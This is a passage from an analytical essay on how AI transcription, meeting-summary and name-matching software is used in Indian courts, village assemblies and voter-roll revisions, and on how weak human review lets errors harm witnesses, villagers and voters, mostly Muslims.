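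So the software should be compared with hurried handwriting, and it may well produce a better record, but the evidence on its accuracy is thin. ThePrint reports that transcripts from early trials in Kerala were full of errors, and that the High Court approved the software after the Malayalam version was updated. It gives no error rates for either version. Adalat AI's chief legal officer said the software was "95 per cent accurate" when sceptical judges in Karnataka talked fast and mixed in legal terms to try to cause errors. The supplier ran that demonstration, and it doesn't show how accurately the software would transcribe a frightened farm worker who has never used a microphone. The Voice of India study found its highest district error rate in Kerala, which is a good reason to test the software with such speakers there, although the study used phone conversations.

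In many Indian courtrooms, the witness answers, the judge restates the answer in formal language, and a typist records the judge's version. N. G. Dinesh, a judge who is also registrar for computers at the Karnataka High Court, told ThePrint that Adalat AI produces its transcript "as the judge speaks". Used this way, the software only has to recognise the judge's speech, though the judge can still misunderstand the witness. If the software transcribes the witness directly, the record may preserve her own words, but it will also contain any errors the software makes in recognising her dialect. Adalat AI seems to know about this problem, since it hired native speakers in several states where accuracy depended heavily on regional dialects.

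### What a wrong word can do to a witness

Suppose a labourer tells a magistrate that her neighbour was not at the well when a fight began. The speech recognition software leaves out the "not" because she used a form common in her district but rare in its training recordings. The magistrate has seven more statements to take that day and signs the transcript without correcting it.

Months later she gives evidence at the trial and again says that the neighbour was not there. The prosecutor reads out the record of her earlier statement, which places him there. She now appears to have changed her story, perhaps under pressure from his family. The judge may disbelieve the rest of her evidence as well, and the neighbour may lose the only witness who could clear him. A witness who contradicts a sworn statement can also be prosecuted for giving false evidence.

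Mistakes in the record of evidence at the trial itself can last even longer. Judges in India move between posts, so the judge who writes the verdict may never have heard the witness. Appeal courts usually work from the written record. Indian evidence law also presumes that a court took a signed deposition properly, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who disputes it.

The criminal procedure code already requires a safeguard. The court must read a witness's completed evidence back to her in the presence of the accused or the accused's lawyer, and correct it if necessary. A judge who disagrees with a correction may record the witness's objection instead. Reading back would catch many errors if courts did it slowly. But a witness who speaks a dialect will hear her evidence in the standard language, perhaps at speed, and may not notice a missing syllable or dare to interrupt a judge. Reading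 back also takes up time that courts adopted the software to save.

The recording is the best protection against errors in the transcript. Dinesh says that Adalat AI saves the audio so that typists can correct the text later. If the court keeps the audio until all appeals are over and lets both sides hear it, the labourer's lawyer can quickly settle a dispute over what was said. The labourer has only her word against the transcript if the court deletes the audio or restricts it to staff.

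### The Kerala High Court's ten rules

The Kerala High Court issued India's first court policy on AI on July 19, 2025, a few months before it made Adalat AI compulsory. The policy covers district court judges and their staff, including interns and law clerks. Breaches may lead to disciplinary action, according to Madhyamam's *Kerala HC issues policy prohibiting AI in judicial decision-making*. Bar & Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* lists the policy's ten rules.

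The first rule makes judges and staff responsible for ensuring that any tool they use is transparent, fair, accountable and confidential. A district judge has no practical way to check whether a speech recogniser is fair to people from another district, so this duty depends on the High Court having tested the tool first. Under the second rule, judges and staff must avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them, mainly to protect confidential information. Approved tools may help with administration, legal research, transcription, translation and summaries of case records. Under the seventh rule, courts may use each tool only for its intended purpose, so a judge could not use a transcription tool to assess whether a witness is lying.

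The third rule advises "extreme caution" even with approved tools and requires judges to verify every legal citation. The fourth requires a qualified translator or a judge to verify translations. No rule is equally specific about who must check a transcript or whether they must listen to the audio. This gap is strange because the state then made automatic transcription compulsory for depositions, and a lawyer cannot look up a witness's words later as they could a citation.

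Under the fifth rule, a person must always supervise administrative uses of AI such as scheduling. The sixth bans the use of AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. This is the policy's firmest rule, but it does not quite cover the labourer's case, in which the software gets one word wrong and a judge then bases a finding on that word without breaking the rule.

The eighth rule requires courts to log every use of an AI tool, including how a person verified the result. If courts record this honestly, the High Court could find out whether judges in one district correct a tenth of the words while judges in another correct none. It could not do so if every entry read only "verified by judge". The ninth rule makes training compulsory.

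The tenth rule requires staff who notice an error to report it promptly to the Principal District Court, whose judge forwards it to the High Court's IT department. This gives engineers a chance to fix the fault everywhere, whereas Bhashini's users seem to have no similar way to get faults fixed. But the rule does not mention reports from witnesses or lawyers, or require anyone to look for the same error in depositions that judges have already signed.

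Jhalnia criticises the policy for binding district courts while leaving the High Court's own judges, whose mistakes affect more people, free to experiment. Gujarat's High Court has since adopted its own policy. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* describes it as much more cautious than Kerala's, with an emphasis on the dangers of relying too much on AI.

### From white paper to draft national rules

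The Supreme Court of India's *White Paper on AI*, published by the court's research centre in November 2025, recommends introducing AI in phases, with human oversight and independent audits, according to Courtbook's *India's Supreme Court releases landmark white paper*. As an example of harm already seen in India, the white paper cites a Karnataka case in which a trial court judge relied on Supreme Court decisions that did not exist. Judges are trained to check legal citations and can look them up in seconds, so the case casts doubt on human review of transcripts, which is harder.

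In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India's AI committee published draft national rules for comment, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). They would apply to every court and tribunal, but each High Court's chief justice would choose when they took effect there. They were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

The draft fills the main gap in Kerala's policy. It allows automatic transcription only if a designated officer reviews the transcript and certifies its accuracy. Courts would have to tell the parties that they had used AI, report errors and biases to a central office in each High Court, and share the lessons with other High Courts. They could not use any system that introduces or worsens bias based on language, caste, sex, disability or economic status, among other grounds. Courts would have a year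 to review the systems they already use. If applied seriously, the language clause would require the Kerala High Court to find out whether Adalat AI works as well for a witness from the hills as for one from Kochi.

Other clauses weaken these protections. One lets the responsible officer skip verifying an AI tool's output if the officer writes down the reasons. This general exception probably cannot override the specific duty to certify transcripts, but the drafters should say so. The draft also exempts reliable administrative tools from checks on each output, but this exemption does not cover depositions because the draft classes recording evidence as judicial work.

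The complaints procedure is narrower still, open only to a "party to a proceeding" whom a prohibited use of AI has harmed. The labourer can't use it, because she is a witness rather than a party and transcription is a permitted use. High Courts may create a wider procedure but do not have to. She could still use other legal remedies, but most witnesses would need to find and pay a lawyer.

The draft also departs from the white paper on audits. It would require courts to audit their AI systems at least once a year, but "in-house", without sharing code, algorithms or datasets with outsiders for an off-site audit. This restriction is reasonable because court recordings contain the names of rape victims and informers. But a High Court that has made a product compulsory has some interest in finding that it works. Outside linguists could test the product on court premises, or on recordings from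 volunteers, without taking any confidential data away. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the association of lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court has also urged caution.

### SabhaSaar and the village minutes

A gram sabha is an assembly of all the registered voters in a village or group of villages. It discusses public works, spending and who should receive benefits such as subsidised housing. The secretary of the elected council, or gram panchayat, writes the minutes. *AI Transforms Gram Sabhas* (2026) mentions long-standing complaints that secretaries kept the minutes badly.

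The Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which oversees village councils, launched SabhaSaar on August 14, 2025. The software uses Bhashini's speech recognition to transcribe an audio or video recording of the meeting, then picks out the decisions and tasks and arranges them as minutes. This goes further than transcription because it leaves out some of what was said. A transcript of a two-hour meeting might include one villager's objection to the route of a drain, but a one-page summary could reduce it to "members discussed the drain" or omit it.

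The rollout was fast. According to Construction World, 12,667 councils used SabhaSaar at the first assemblies after the launch, 77,198 did so on October 2, and 92,034 had adopted it by November 28. By February 2026 it had processed more than 115,000 meetings, according to Digital Watch's *The Future of Public Safety AI-Powered Citizen-Centric Policing in India* (2026). Policy Circle's *SabhaSaar* reports that more than 118,000 of the country's roughly 250,000 councils had joined by March. These figures suggest little more than one meeting per council. Many secretaries may have tried it once, on a day when the ministry was encouraging everyone to use it, so it is too early to say that villages rely on it.

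Delhi's state legislature was more cautious with the same technology. In August 2026 its Speaker invited Bhashini to transcribe and translate proceedings as a trial, promised a careful review of the output, and put off any wider use until after that review (IANS's *Delhi Assembly Tests BHASHINI AI Transcription* (2026)). Villagers needed such a trial more, because they lack the staff, microphones and gallery reporters that Delhi's legislators can use to correct the record.

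Accounts differ on how many languages SabhaSaar covers. Construction World reports that the minister, in a written answer to Parliament, gave 13 for transcribing speech and 22 for translating text. The Press Information Bureau says 14, and Policy Circle says 23. The speech figure matters most to villagers, because the software has to transcribe what they say before it can translate it.

### Assemblies in languages the software lacks

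SabhaSaar handles speech in 13 languages, so it lacks at least nine of the 22 scheduled languages. It is even less likely to cover unscheduled tribal languages such as Bhili and Gondi, since official accounts name only Bhashini as its source of language technology, not Adi Vaani, the government's tribal-language project.

Village assemblies have more power in many tribal areas than elsewhere. A 1996 law on the Scheduled Areas, tribal regions in ten states, requires the authorities to consult the assembly or village council before they acquire land. Under the Forest Rights Act of 2006, the assembly starts the process of recognising claims to forest land. In 2013 the Supreme Court left it to village assemblies in Odisha's Niyamgiri hills to consider whether a bauxite mine would violate their religious and cultural rights. All twelve assemblies rejected the mine. Many of the villagers were Dongria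 Kondh, who speak Kuvi, an unscheduled language. The Court had a district judge observe the meetings, which is a much stronger check than letting a council secretary edit a draft.

If a secretary records an assembly held in Gondi and sets SabhaSaar to Hindi, the software may produce nothing usable. The secretary would then have to write the minutes by hand, as before, and the village would lose only time. It would be worse if the software produced minutes that were plausible but wrong. *Dialect Matters* reports a recogniser replacing Garhwali words with real Hindi ones. Gondi is not related to Hindi, so the transcript would probably make less sense than the Garhwali one, but a summarising model can turn even a very poor transcript into tidy sentences.

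The risk is greatest in meetings held in more than one language. For example, an official might explain a road project in Hindi and three villagers might object in Gondi. If the software can transcribe only Hindi, the minutes will show a presentation with no objections, even if nobody acted in bad faith. Secretaries may also start asking people to speak Hindi for the recording, which would silence the same villagers.

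The minister told Parliament that officials "are allowed to review, validate and edit draft minutes" before approving them, according to Tech Observer. They need this power to correct misheard names and sums of money, but it is hard to reconcile with the Press Information Bureau's description of the minutes as "unbiased records". If villagers complained because a secretary left out their objections, the same secretary could still delete those objections from the draft. In the Hasdeo Arand forest in Chhattisgarh, villagers have said for years that officials forged the assembly resolutions consenting to a coal mine. Software would not stop someone willing to forge a resolution, and might make the forgery look more official.

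A recording, however, could help villagers a great deal. Before SabhaSaar, villagers who disputed what an assembly had decided usually had only their word against the secretary's, but now there is often audio. They can raise a mistake at the next assembly, complain to a higher official or go to a High Court. They can also request electronic records, including recordings, under the right to information law. A council might refuse because the recording contains personal information, but that would be hard to justify, since anyone in the village could have attended the meeting. The request is useless if the council has deleted the file, so the ministry should set a minimum period for keeping recordings and unedited drafts. It should also let villagers attach an objection to the minutes in their own language.

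### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Every rule in this area depends on a person noticing what the software got wrong. Research on other jobs suggests people are not very good at this when busy. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people working with automated aids. Both experts and beginners missed the aids' mistakes. They monitored the automation less closely when other tasks competed for their attention, and training or instructions did not prevent them from relying on it too much.

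Two American studies of medical dictation offer a closer comparison to court transcription. *Incidence of Speech Recognition Errors in the Emergency Department* (Goss, Zhou and Weiner, 2016) examined 100 notes that emergency doctors had dictated to speech recognition software. Of these, 71 contained errors, and 15 contained at least one that could have affected a patient's care. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) measured errors in 217 documents at three stages. The software's text had 7.4 errors per 100 words, which fell to 0.4 after professional transcriptionists corrected it and to 0.3 after the doctors signed it.

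The software in these studies is old, and the researchers counted errors in different ways, so the numbers do not apply to Indian courts. The studies are still useful for comparing who checked the text. The transcriptionists had the audio and correcting text was their whole job, while the emergency doctors were also looking after patients. ThePrint describes the judge in Patna skimming the transcript and making a few corrections, which sounds more like the emergency department. In Karnataka, typists correct the text from saved audio, which is closer to the transcriptionists' better arrangement, provided that courts keep the typists. Some stenographers told ThePrint that they expected the software to take over their work.

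Checking transcripts remains a problem even with better software. At 95% accuracy, a 2,000-word deposition contains about 100 wrong words. A reviewer who catches 90 of them leaves ten in the signed record, and one of those may be a missing "not". Replaying the deposition at normal speaking speed would take about 15 minutes. The Patna judge sometimes hears nearly ten witnesses in a day, so full checking would add about two and a half hours, much of the time that the software saved. At 99% accuracy, there are only 20 wrong words, but a judge who has read five clean pages is likely to read the sixth less carefully. Jhalnia fears that review will become "mere ratification". Election officials who must sign off on long lists of flagged voters face the same pressure.

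In court, two opposing lawyers hear the witness, and at least one of them usually has a reason to object to a wrong word in the transcript. This check is weaker when the accused has an overworked legal aid lawyer, or when a magistrate takes a statement before trial with no opposing lawyer present. A village secretary knows the people and the place names, and may correct a transcript better than a stranger could. But often nobody with an opposing interest sees the village's draft, and the people with most reason to object may be unable to read it.

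For a modest sum, a High Court could measure how well its checking works. It could pick one in every hundred depositions at random, have someone who speaks the witness's dialect transcribe the audio again, and count the errors left in the signed version. Comparing the results by district, and by whether the software transcribed the judge or the witness, would show where courts need a typist. The ministry could do the same with village minutes, though its checkers should look mainly for missing objections.

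Villages could also borrow the courts' oldest safeguard by having the secretary read the draft decisions aloud before the assembly breaks up. The secretary could read them in the language people used in the meeting, with an interpreter if necessary, and record any corrections. This would add perhaps ten minutes to a meeting, and people who cannot read could help check the record.

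## Name matching in West Bengal's voter roll

In December 2025 the Election Commission of India used software to compare the names of West Bengal's voters with lists from 2002. The software flagged about 13 million people, nearly two-thirds of them because of their father's name. By the state election in April 2026, about 2.7 million voters had lost their place on the roll after hearings and a review by judicial officers. Appeal tribunals have since ruled in favour of voters in about nine cases out of ten, but they have decided only a small fraction of the appeals.

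### From a paper list to a summons

The Commission calls the exercise a Special Intensive Revision. Officials visit every household and register voters afresh. West Bengal's previous one was in 2002. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, pieced together how the exercise worked by reading internal records, interviewing officials and watching them use the software.

Booth officers, who each look after the voters of one polling station, began by handing out forms. Voters had to find themselves or a relative, in practice a parent or grandparent, on the 2002 list. The Commission called this "mapping" and at first promised that mapped voters would not need to produce documents. Booth officers then typed the completed forms into an app.

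To check these links, the Commission digitised the 2002 paper lists, most of which were in Bengali. Software converted the names to English and compared them with the new forms. Each step could introduce errors. *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters* (Upadhaya, 2026) describes a former secretary of the state's madrasah board whose entry read "Rejanul Karim Tarafdar pata Abdul Naim Tarafdar". The software had misread *pita*, Bengali for "father", and run his name and his father's together. Sabir Ahamed, who founded the Sabar Institute, a Kolkata research group that has studied the revision closely, told the fact-checking website Alt News that the name Abdul Jabbar, which Bengali lists abbreviate, could come out as "Ah! Jabbar".

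The first check found about 3.2 million voters with no link to the 2002 list, although some of them were on the paper version. On December 29, two days after the first summonses went out, the state's chief electoral officer acknowledged "sporadic errors in conversion" of the old rolls. Booth officers who found a voter's name on the paper version could now tell the voter there was no need to attend.

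A second check covered people who had already passed the first. It flagged a "logical discrepancy" if the relative's name differed from the 2002 entry, if more than six voters claimed the same ancestor, or if a voter's gender did not fit the name. It also flagged cases where a parent was not 15 to 45 years older than the voter, or a grandparent was less than 40 years older. Officials in Uttar Pradesh, however, told The Reporters' Collective that the age gap had to be 18 to 45 years for parents and over 50 for grandparents.

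In January officials began summoning these voters as well. By January 24 they had prepared more than 15 million summonses and delivered 9.5 million, and about 3 million people had attended a hearing.

### Reconciling the numbers

Reports disagree about how many people the second check flagged. The Reporters' Collective found 13.1 million, or 17% of the electorate, in an internal list from mid-December. The Wire, a news site, reports that the count fell from an initial 16.3 million to 13.4 million, and Alt News gives 13.6 million. By January 2 the total was reportedly down to 9.5 million, but the summonses prepared three weeks later imply nearly 12 million. The Commission kept changing the software during these weeks, so the counts probably come from different days.

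The later stages are clearer. The economist Ray (2026), in *SIR and the BJP's Bengal Majority*, reconciled the official figures.

| Stage | Voters |
|---|---|
| Roll before the revision, October 27, 2025 | 76,637,529 |
| Removed after the household visits as dead, moved, absent, duplicate or "other" | 5,820,899 |
| Removed after objections, by February 28, 2026 | 546,053 |
| Still undecided on February 28 ("under adjudication") | 6,006,675 |
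| Of these, restored before the election | 3,250,592 |
| Of these, deleted before the election | 2,716,393 |

The last two rows add up to 39,690 fewer voters than the total under adjudication, and Ray could not find out what happened to those 39,690. All deletions together come to 9,083,345, the same total as in Millennium Post's *ECI roll revision pushes voter deletions past 90 lakh*.

Software flagged voters but did not decide whom to delete. Officials had settled about half of the flagged cases by the end of February, and judicial officers decided most of the others. No public count shows how many of the 2.7 million deleted voters had a name flag rather than an age or family flag. Some of the 6 million may also have been people with no link to the 2002 list, whom the first check had picked out. If nearly all of the deleted voters came from the second check, about one flagged voter in five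 ended up off the roll.

### Names, ages and large families

The Wire lists 8.5 million flags for the father's name, 2.36 million for more than six descendants, 1.29 million for gender and 1.08 million for a parent less than 15 years older. A further 1.93 million fell under another age rule. The total is about 15.2 million flags on 13.4 million people, so some people must have had more than one.

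Better name matching would not have helped voters who were flagged because they had many siblings. The Commission defended the family-size rule by pointing to extreme cases, including one person whom 389 voters had named as an ancestor. But according to its figures, only 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, and 50 had more than 20. Those 8,682 people can account for at most about 180,000 of the flagged voters. The other 2.2 million or so belonged to families in which seven to ten voters had named the same parent or grandparent, which is ordinary in rural Bengal.

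The age rules also flagged real families. West Bengal has one of India's highest rates of child marriage, and The Wire found that flags for young parents were more common in districts with larger tribal populations (a correlation of 0.64).

Some age flags resulted from errors in reading Bengali. Officials sent a notice to the Nobel laureate Amartya Sen because his mother appeared to be less than 15 years older than him. The software had apparently misread the Bengali digit for 4, which looks like an English 8. The Commission quickly corrected Sen's record, but a farmer with the same problem had to take documents to a hearing.

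### How two spellings become a mismatch

A common way to compare names is edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be replaced, added or removed to turn one spelling into the other. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

"Mondal" and "Mandal" differ by one letter in six, so they are 83% similar (1 − 1/6). "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" differ by two letters in eight, so they are 75% similar. A program that flags any pair below 80% will flag "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" but not "Mondal" and "Mandal", although each pair consists of ordinary spellings of the same name.

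| Pair | Changes | Similarity | With an 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain / Hussain | 1 in 7 | 86% | Pass |
| Mondal / Mandal | 1 in 6 | 83% | Pass |
| Kamal / Kamala | 1 in 6 | 83% | Pass |
| Chowdhury / Choudhary | 2 in 9 | 78% | Flag |
| Mohammed / Muhammad | 2 in 8 | 75% | Flag |
| Roy / Ray | 1 in 3 | 67% | Flag |
| Xalxo / Khalkho | 4 in 7 | 43% | Flag |
| Chattopadhyay / Chatterjee | 8 in 13 | 38% | Flag |
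| Mohammed / Md | 6 in 8 | 25% | Flag |

Kamal is usually a man's name and Kamala a woman's, but the score treats them as being as similar as Mondal and Mandal, two spellings of the same surname. A one-letter difference also counts for more in a short name, because it is a larger share of the letters. Xalxo is a surname among the Oraon, a tribal community. Most families spell it with an x in English, but the software transliterated the Bengali as "Khalkho".

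Lowering the cutoff to 70% would match Mohammed with Muhammad but not with Md, the usual abbreviation. It would also match more pairs of different people. A list of equivalent forms would work better, since clerks in Kolkata know that Md is Mohammed, Sk is Sheikh and Chatterjee is Chattopadhyay. The Commission might also have avoided many errors by comparing the names in Bengali, because according to Ahamed the current rolls outside Kolkata are in Bengali too.

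The 80% cutoff is only an illustration. The Commission has not published its name-matching rule, and The Reporters' Collective found no manual, written protocol or accuracy test for the software. It is not clear whether the software used edit distance. Md Firoz Uddin Ahmed, a schoolteacher, told Upadhaya he believed officials had summoned him because the 2002 roll left out the "Md". The two versions of his full name are 85% similar, so an 80% cutoff would have counted them as a match. If he is right about the reason, the software used a stricter cutoff or compared names in some other way.

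A senior election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitised lists were 95% or 60% accurate. The Commission could have found out within weeks by having Bengali readers check a few thousand entries against the paper lists, and by counting the false flags on those entries.

### The Commission's defence

In the Supreme Court, the Commission denied that the software decided anything. It said there was "no automated generation of notices" and that registration officers, who are responsible for the roll in each constituency, signed the notices after "application of mind". According to press reports citing unnamed senior officials, booth officers were instructed to settle minor errors without a hearing.

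Two registration officers told The Reporters' Collective that they were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day, each with a few deputies. If five people share 4,000 notices over eight hours, each notice gets about 36 seconds, which is barely enough to read two names and too little to look for a paper record. A senior state official said it was "a question of degree" whether this counted as application of mind. Booth officers, who often know the families, could have cleared many cases quickly. But one said he had served a notice even when the difference was a single syllable, because he did not want to take the risk.

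The Commission argued that the hearings would correct the errors, but The Reporters' Collective watched one registration officer open the software and find that the button for approving voters had disappeared. He could now delete a voter or forward the case to the district office. Approval also required several other officials to agree, and voters left the hearing without a decision. In the district office, a recent engineering graduate was checking 300 to 350 cases a day, using notes she and her colleagues had made because they had no written checklist. One constituency accepted tax cards and ration cards as evidence for flagged voters, though neither was on the official list.

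The officials who checked these flags had even less time than judges have to check automatic transcripts. Keeping a flag was also much safer for them than clearing it, because they might have to answer for wrongly clearing someone, whereas the voter suffered the consequences of a wrongly kept flag. Sheik Afsar Ali, a tailor in Kolkata, told Upadhaya that he travelled more than 100 kilometres to his hearing, lost a day's wages and spent nearly 1,000 rupees.

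The Commission had doubted this kind of software before. In November 2025 it told the Supreme Court that an older program for finding duplicate voters gave "variable" results and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission switched that program back on eight days later.

There was a good case for revising the roll. The Commission removed 2.42 million people as dead, and Ray calculates that this number matches about five and a half years of deaths that earlier updates had missed. But the household visits identified these deaths without the second check.

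### What happened to Muslim voters

Muslims made up about 27% of West Bengal's population in the 2011 census. The Week (2026) published a breakdown of the deletions by religion, compiled by an unnamed private research organisation.

| Stage of deletion | Voters deleted | Muslim share |
|---|---|---|
| After the household visits | 5.82 million | 23% |
| After objections | 0.55 million | 2% |
| After adjudication | 2.70 million | 66% |
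| All stages | 9.06 million | 34% |

Most deleted voters were Hindu, a fact that defenders of the revision could cite. The religious mix was very different at the adjudication stage, which most cases reached because the software had flagged them. The Week does not explain how the researchers determined each voter's religion, but their totals closely match the official ones.

Alt News is more open about its method. The Commission publishes the roll as scanned images, so Alt News had two AI models extract the text separately and compared the results. It then inferred each voter's religion from the full name. In six constituencies with about 1.28 million voters, it found that 42.2% of Muslims and 3.5% of Hindus were under adjudication. The gap was much smaller in the two Kolkata seats, where Muslims were about three times as likely as Hindus to be under adjudication. In Manikchak, where there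 are nearly as many Hindus as Muslims, 97.4% of those under adjudication were Muslim.

Names are an imperfect guide to religion, and a watermark made some of the entries under adjudication hard to read. Alt News rated 93.9% of its classifications in the Kolkata seats as high-confidence, and errors in the rest could not explain a threefold gap, or the larger one in Manikchak. The choice of seats is a bigger limitation. Muslims make up 52% of voters in the six constituencies, nearly twice their share of the state's population, so the twelvefold gap across these seats does not apply to West Bengal as a whole.

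The Wire compared constituencies across the state. Those with more Muslims had more voters under adjudication and more deletions at that stage, but not more deletions after the household visits. This comparison alone cannot show which residents lost their vote, but together with Alt News's records of individual voters, it is strong evidence that the process affected Muslims far more than Hindus.

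In Bhabanipur, a Kolkata seat, Alt News counted 8,083 Muslims under adjudication, 51.8% of all voters under adjudication. (Scroll's *Bengal SIR* misreports this as 51.8% of Muslim voters.) According to the Sabar Institute, later lists deleted 1,554 Muslims and 2,321 other voters, about 19% of the Muslims under adjudication and 31% of the others. If the judicial officers applied the same standard to everyone, the flags on Muslims were weaker on average. This is only one seat, and in Nandigram 94.5% of the deleted voters were Muslim.

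Hindus also suffered. The Matuas, a largely Hindu community with roots in what is now Bangladesh, often could not link themselves to the 2002 list at all. In May 2026 the People's Archive of Rural India found large crowds of them queuing at their main temple for documents they hoped would prove their citizenship.

### Uneven effect and intent

Ahamed goes further and alleges that someone deliberately set up the software to pick out Muslims, perhaps with an instruction such as "mark Muslim names for logical discrepancy". He argues that such a large skew would be extremely unlikely otherwise. He also points out that the first check found very few unlinked voters in Muslim-majority districts such as Malda and Murshidabad, but the second check, soon afterwards, put those districts at the top of the list.

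A large skew can arise without such an instruction. Many Bengali Muslims have no fixed family surname, and "Md", "Sheikh", "Begum" or "Khatun" may appear on one document and not on the next. A program that does not recognise these forms will consistently flag Muslims more often, however many voters it checks. The family-size rule has a similar effect. Across districts, The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 between the Muslim share of the population and the share of voters flagged under the rule.

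Madhya Pradesh, which has few Muslims, gives another reason for doubt. The Reporters' Collective reported that the same kind of check flagged 23.5 million voters there, or 41% of the electorate, compared with 17% in West Bengal. Ahamed told Alt News that flags were relatively limited in other states, which is clearly wrong for Madhya Pradesh. But West Bengal was the only state where millions of cases went on to judicial officers, so the Madhya Pradesh figures are evidence about the software, not about what officials did with its results.

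The Commission could settle much of this by releasing the code and a list of flags showing which rule triggered each one. Researchers could then check whether Hindu and Muslim names with equally large spelling differences were equally likely to be flagged. Equal rates would be strong evidence against deliberate targeting through the software, but they would not excuse the Commission for continuing to use the flags after its own staff had found errors. They also would not rule out a claim of indirect discrimination, which does not require proof of intent.

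### The Supreme Court and the appeals

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court used its special powers to bring in judicial officers, some of them from the neighbouring states of Jharkhand and Odisha. Nearly 700 officers reviewed the 6 million cases in less than seven weeks, an average of more than 8,500 cases each, or nearly 200 a day with no days off. The Wire found that rejection rates varied sharply between constituencies, which suggests that the officers did not all apply the same standard. *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals* (Jain, 2026) reports that a group of deleted voters told the Court in October that they had received neither notice nor a reasoned order.

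In March the Court ordered 19 appeal tribunals to be set up and directed that anyone they cleared before April 21 be allowed to vote in the first phase of the election (Institute of South Asian Studies, 2026). Polling took place on April 23 and 29, far too soon for most appeals to be decided.

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally, won 207 of the 294 seats. Ray found 26 of these in which the number of voters deleted after adjudication exceeded the BJP's winning margin. Even if all those voters had voted for the runner-up, the party would have kept 181 seats, well above the 148 it needed. But the deletions could have changed the result in individual seats such as Rajarhat New Town, where the BJP won by 316 votes and 24,132 people had lost their vote after adjudication.

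On May 27 the Supreme Court upheld the revision in Bihar as constitutional and proportionate, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise*. The Commission had not used the logical-discrepancy check in Bihar, so the judgment leaves room to argue that the check was unlawful in West Bengal. But the Court confirmed the Commission's broad power to revise rolls, which Verfassungsblog's *Power Without Oversight* (2026) criticises.

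By August 7 the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals and ruled for inclusion in 75,443 of them, or 91%. Chatterjee, in *West Bengal SIR*, took these figures from an official reply to a right to information request. The rate may not hold for the appeals still waiting. The Wire reports that people with lawyers and connections had a much better chance at the tribunals, and their cases may also have come up first. Even so, tens of thousands of people had missed an election they had a right to vote in.

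The tribunals are slow. In September the Commission reported 3,820,683 appeals, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026) reports that the tribunals had decided 126,194 by September 21. People can appeal against someone else's inclusion as well as their own deletion. In August lawyers told the Court that 80% of the appeals challenged inclusions, according to Jain's *West Bengal SIR* (2026). But in November the Court heard that deleted voters had filed about 2.2 million appeals and that the other 1.6 million challenged inclusions. The Commission's September affidavit gave no breakdown, so it is hard to say which figure is right.

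On November 23 the Court told the tribunals to hear deleted voters first and postpone challenges to inclusion. Roy, in *West Bengal SIR*, reports that the Court also ordered the Commission to add tribunal members and find more central premises in Kolkata. Voters in the city get priority because municipal elections are approaching. The petitioners put the success rate by then at about 93%, according to Webindia123's *WB SIR* (2026).

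This order should help, but the tribunals also need to work much faster. Between August 7 and September 21 they decided fewer than 1,000 appeals a day, and at that pace 2.2 million would take about six years. In August the Court had said that the tribunals should decide all appeals before the 2029 parliamentary election at the latest.

The petitioners' lawyer told the Court in November that some deleted voters were having trouble getting subsidised food. The Court had said in August that complaints about food benefits would have to go to the Calcutta High Court. BJP leaders, including the new chief minister, have also suggested that deleted voters would be treated as non-Indians, which The Reporters' Collective says goes against limits the Supreme Court set. A person can therefore have trouble getting subsidised food, or have their citizenship questioned, because of a deletion that a tribunal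 may well reverse.

### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

Telangana had already used name matching to decide who should receive welfare. Its Samagra Vedika system links records that seem to belong to the same person across government databases, such as those for ration cards, vehicles and property. If it links a poor family to a car, officials may conclude that the family is too well off for subsidised food.

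Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that Bismillah Bee's family lost its food benefits because the system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The Supreme Court's 2022 order for field checks on cancelled ration cards gave such families a chance to be heard, but by then some had gone without subsidised food for years.

In West Bengal, the software treated two spellings of one person's name as two people, the reverse of the usual mistake. A strict cutoff would have kept "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" apart, since they are only 57% similar by edit distance, but a looser one would have prevented the error for many people named Mohammed in West Bengal. An agency cannot set a safe cutoff without deciding which mistake does more harm. In both states, an official could have avoided the harm by checking with the family before taking anything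 away.

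## Maharashtra's speech test for suspected migrants

The western state of Maharashtra is developing software to help police pick out suspected illegal migrants by the way they speak. It is meant to identify Bangladeshis and Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, many of whom fled to Bangladesh. As in West Bengal, officials say the software will only flag people for further checks. But Maharashtra's software would infer a person's legal status from an accent, whereas West Bengal's at least compared two written records of the same voter.

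### What the state has announced

Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis announced the language tool on January 11, 2026, while releasing his alliance's manifesto for Mumbai's municipal election. "With AI, we'll identify and deport 100% Bangladeshis," he said. The state's information technology department is building it with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, on a budget of 30 million rupees. According to *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals* (Gupta, 2026), the software will use accent, tone and vocabulary to distinguish between Bangladeshis and Bengali speakers from West Bengal. Police would then check the documents of anyone it flagged.

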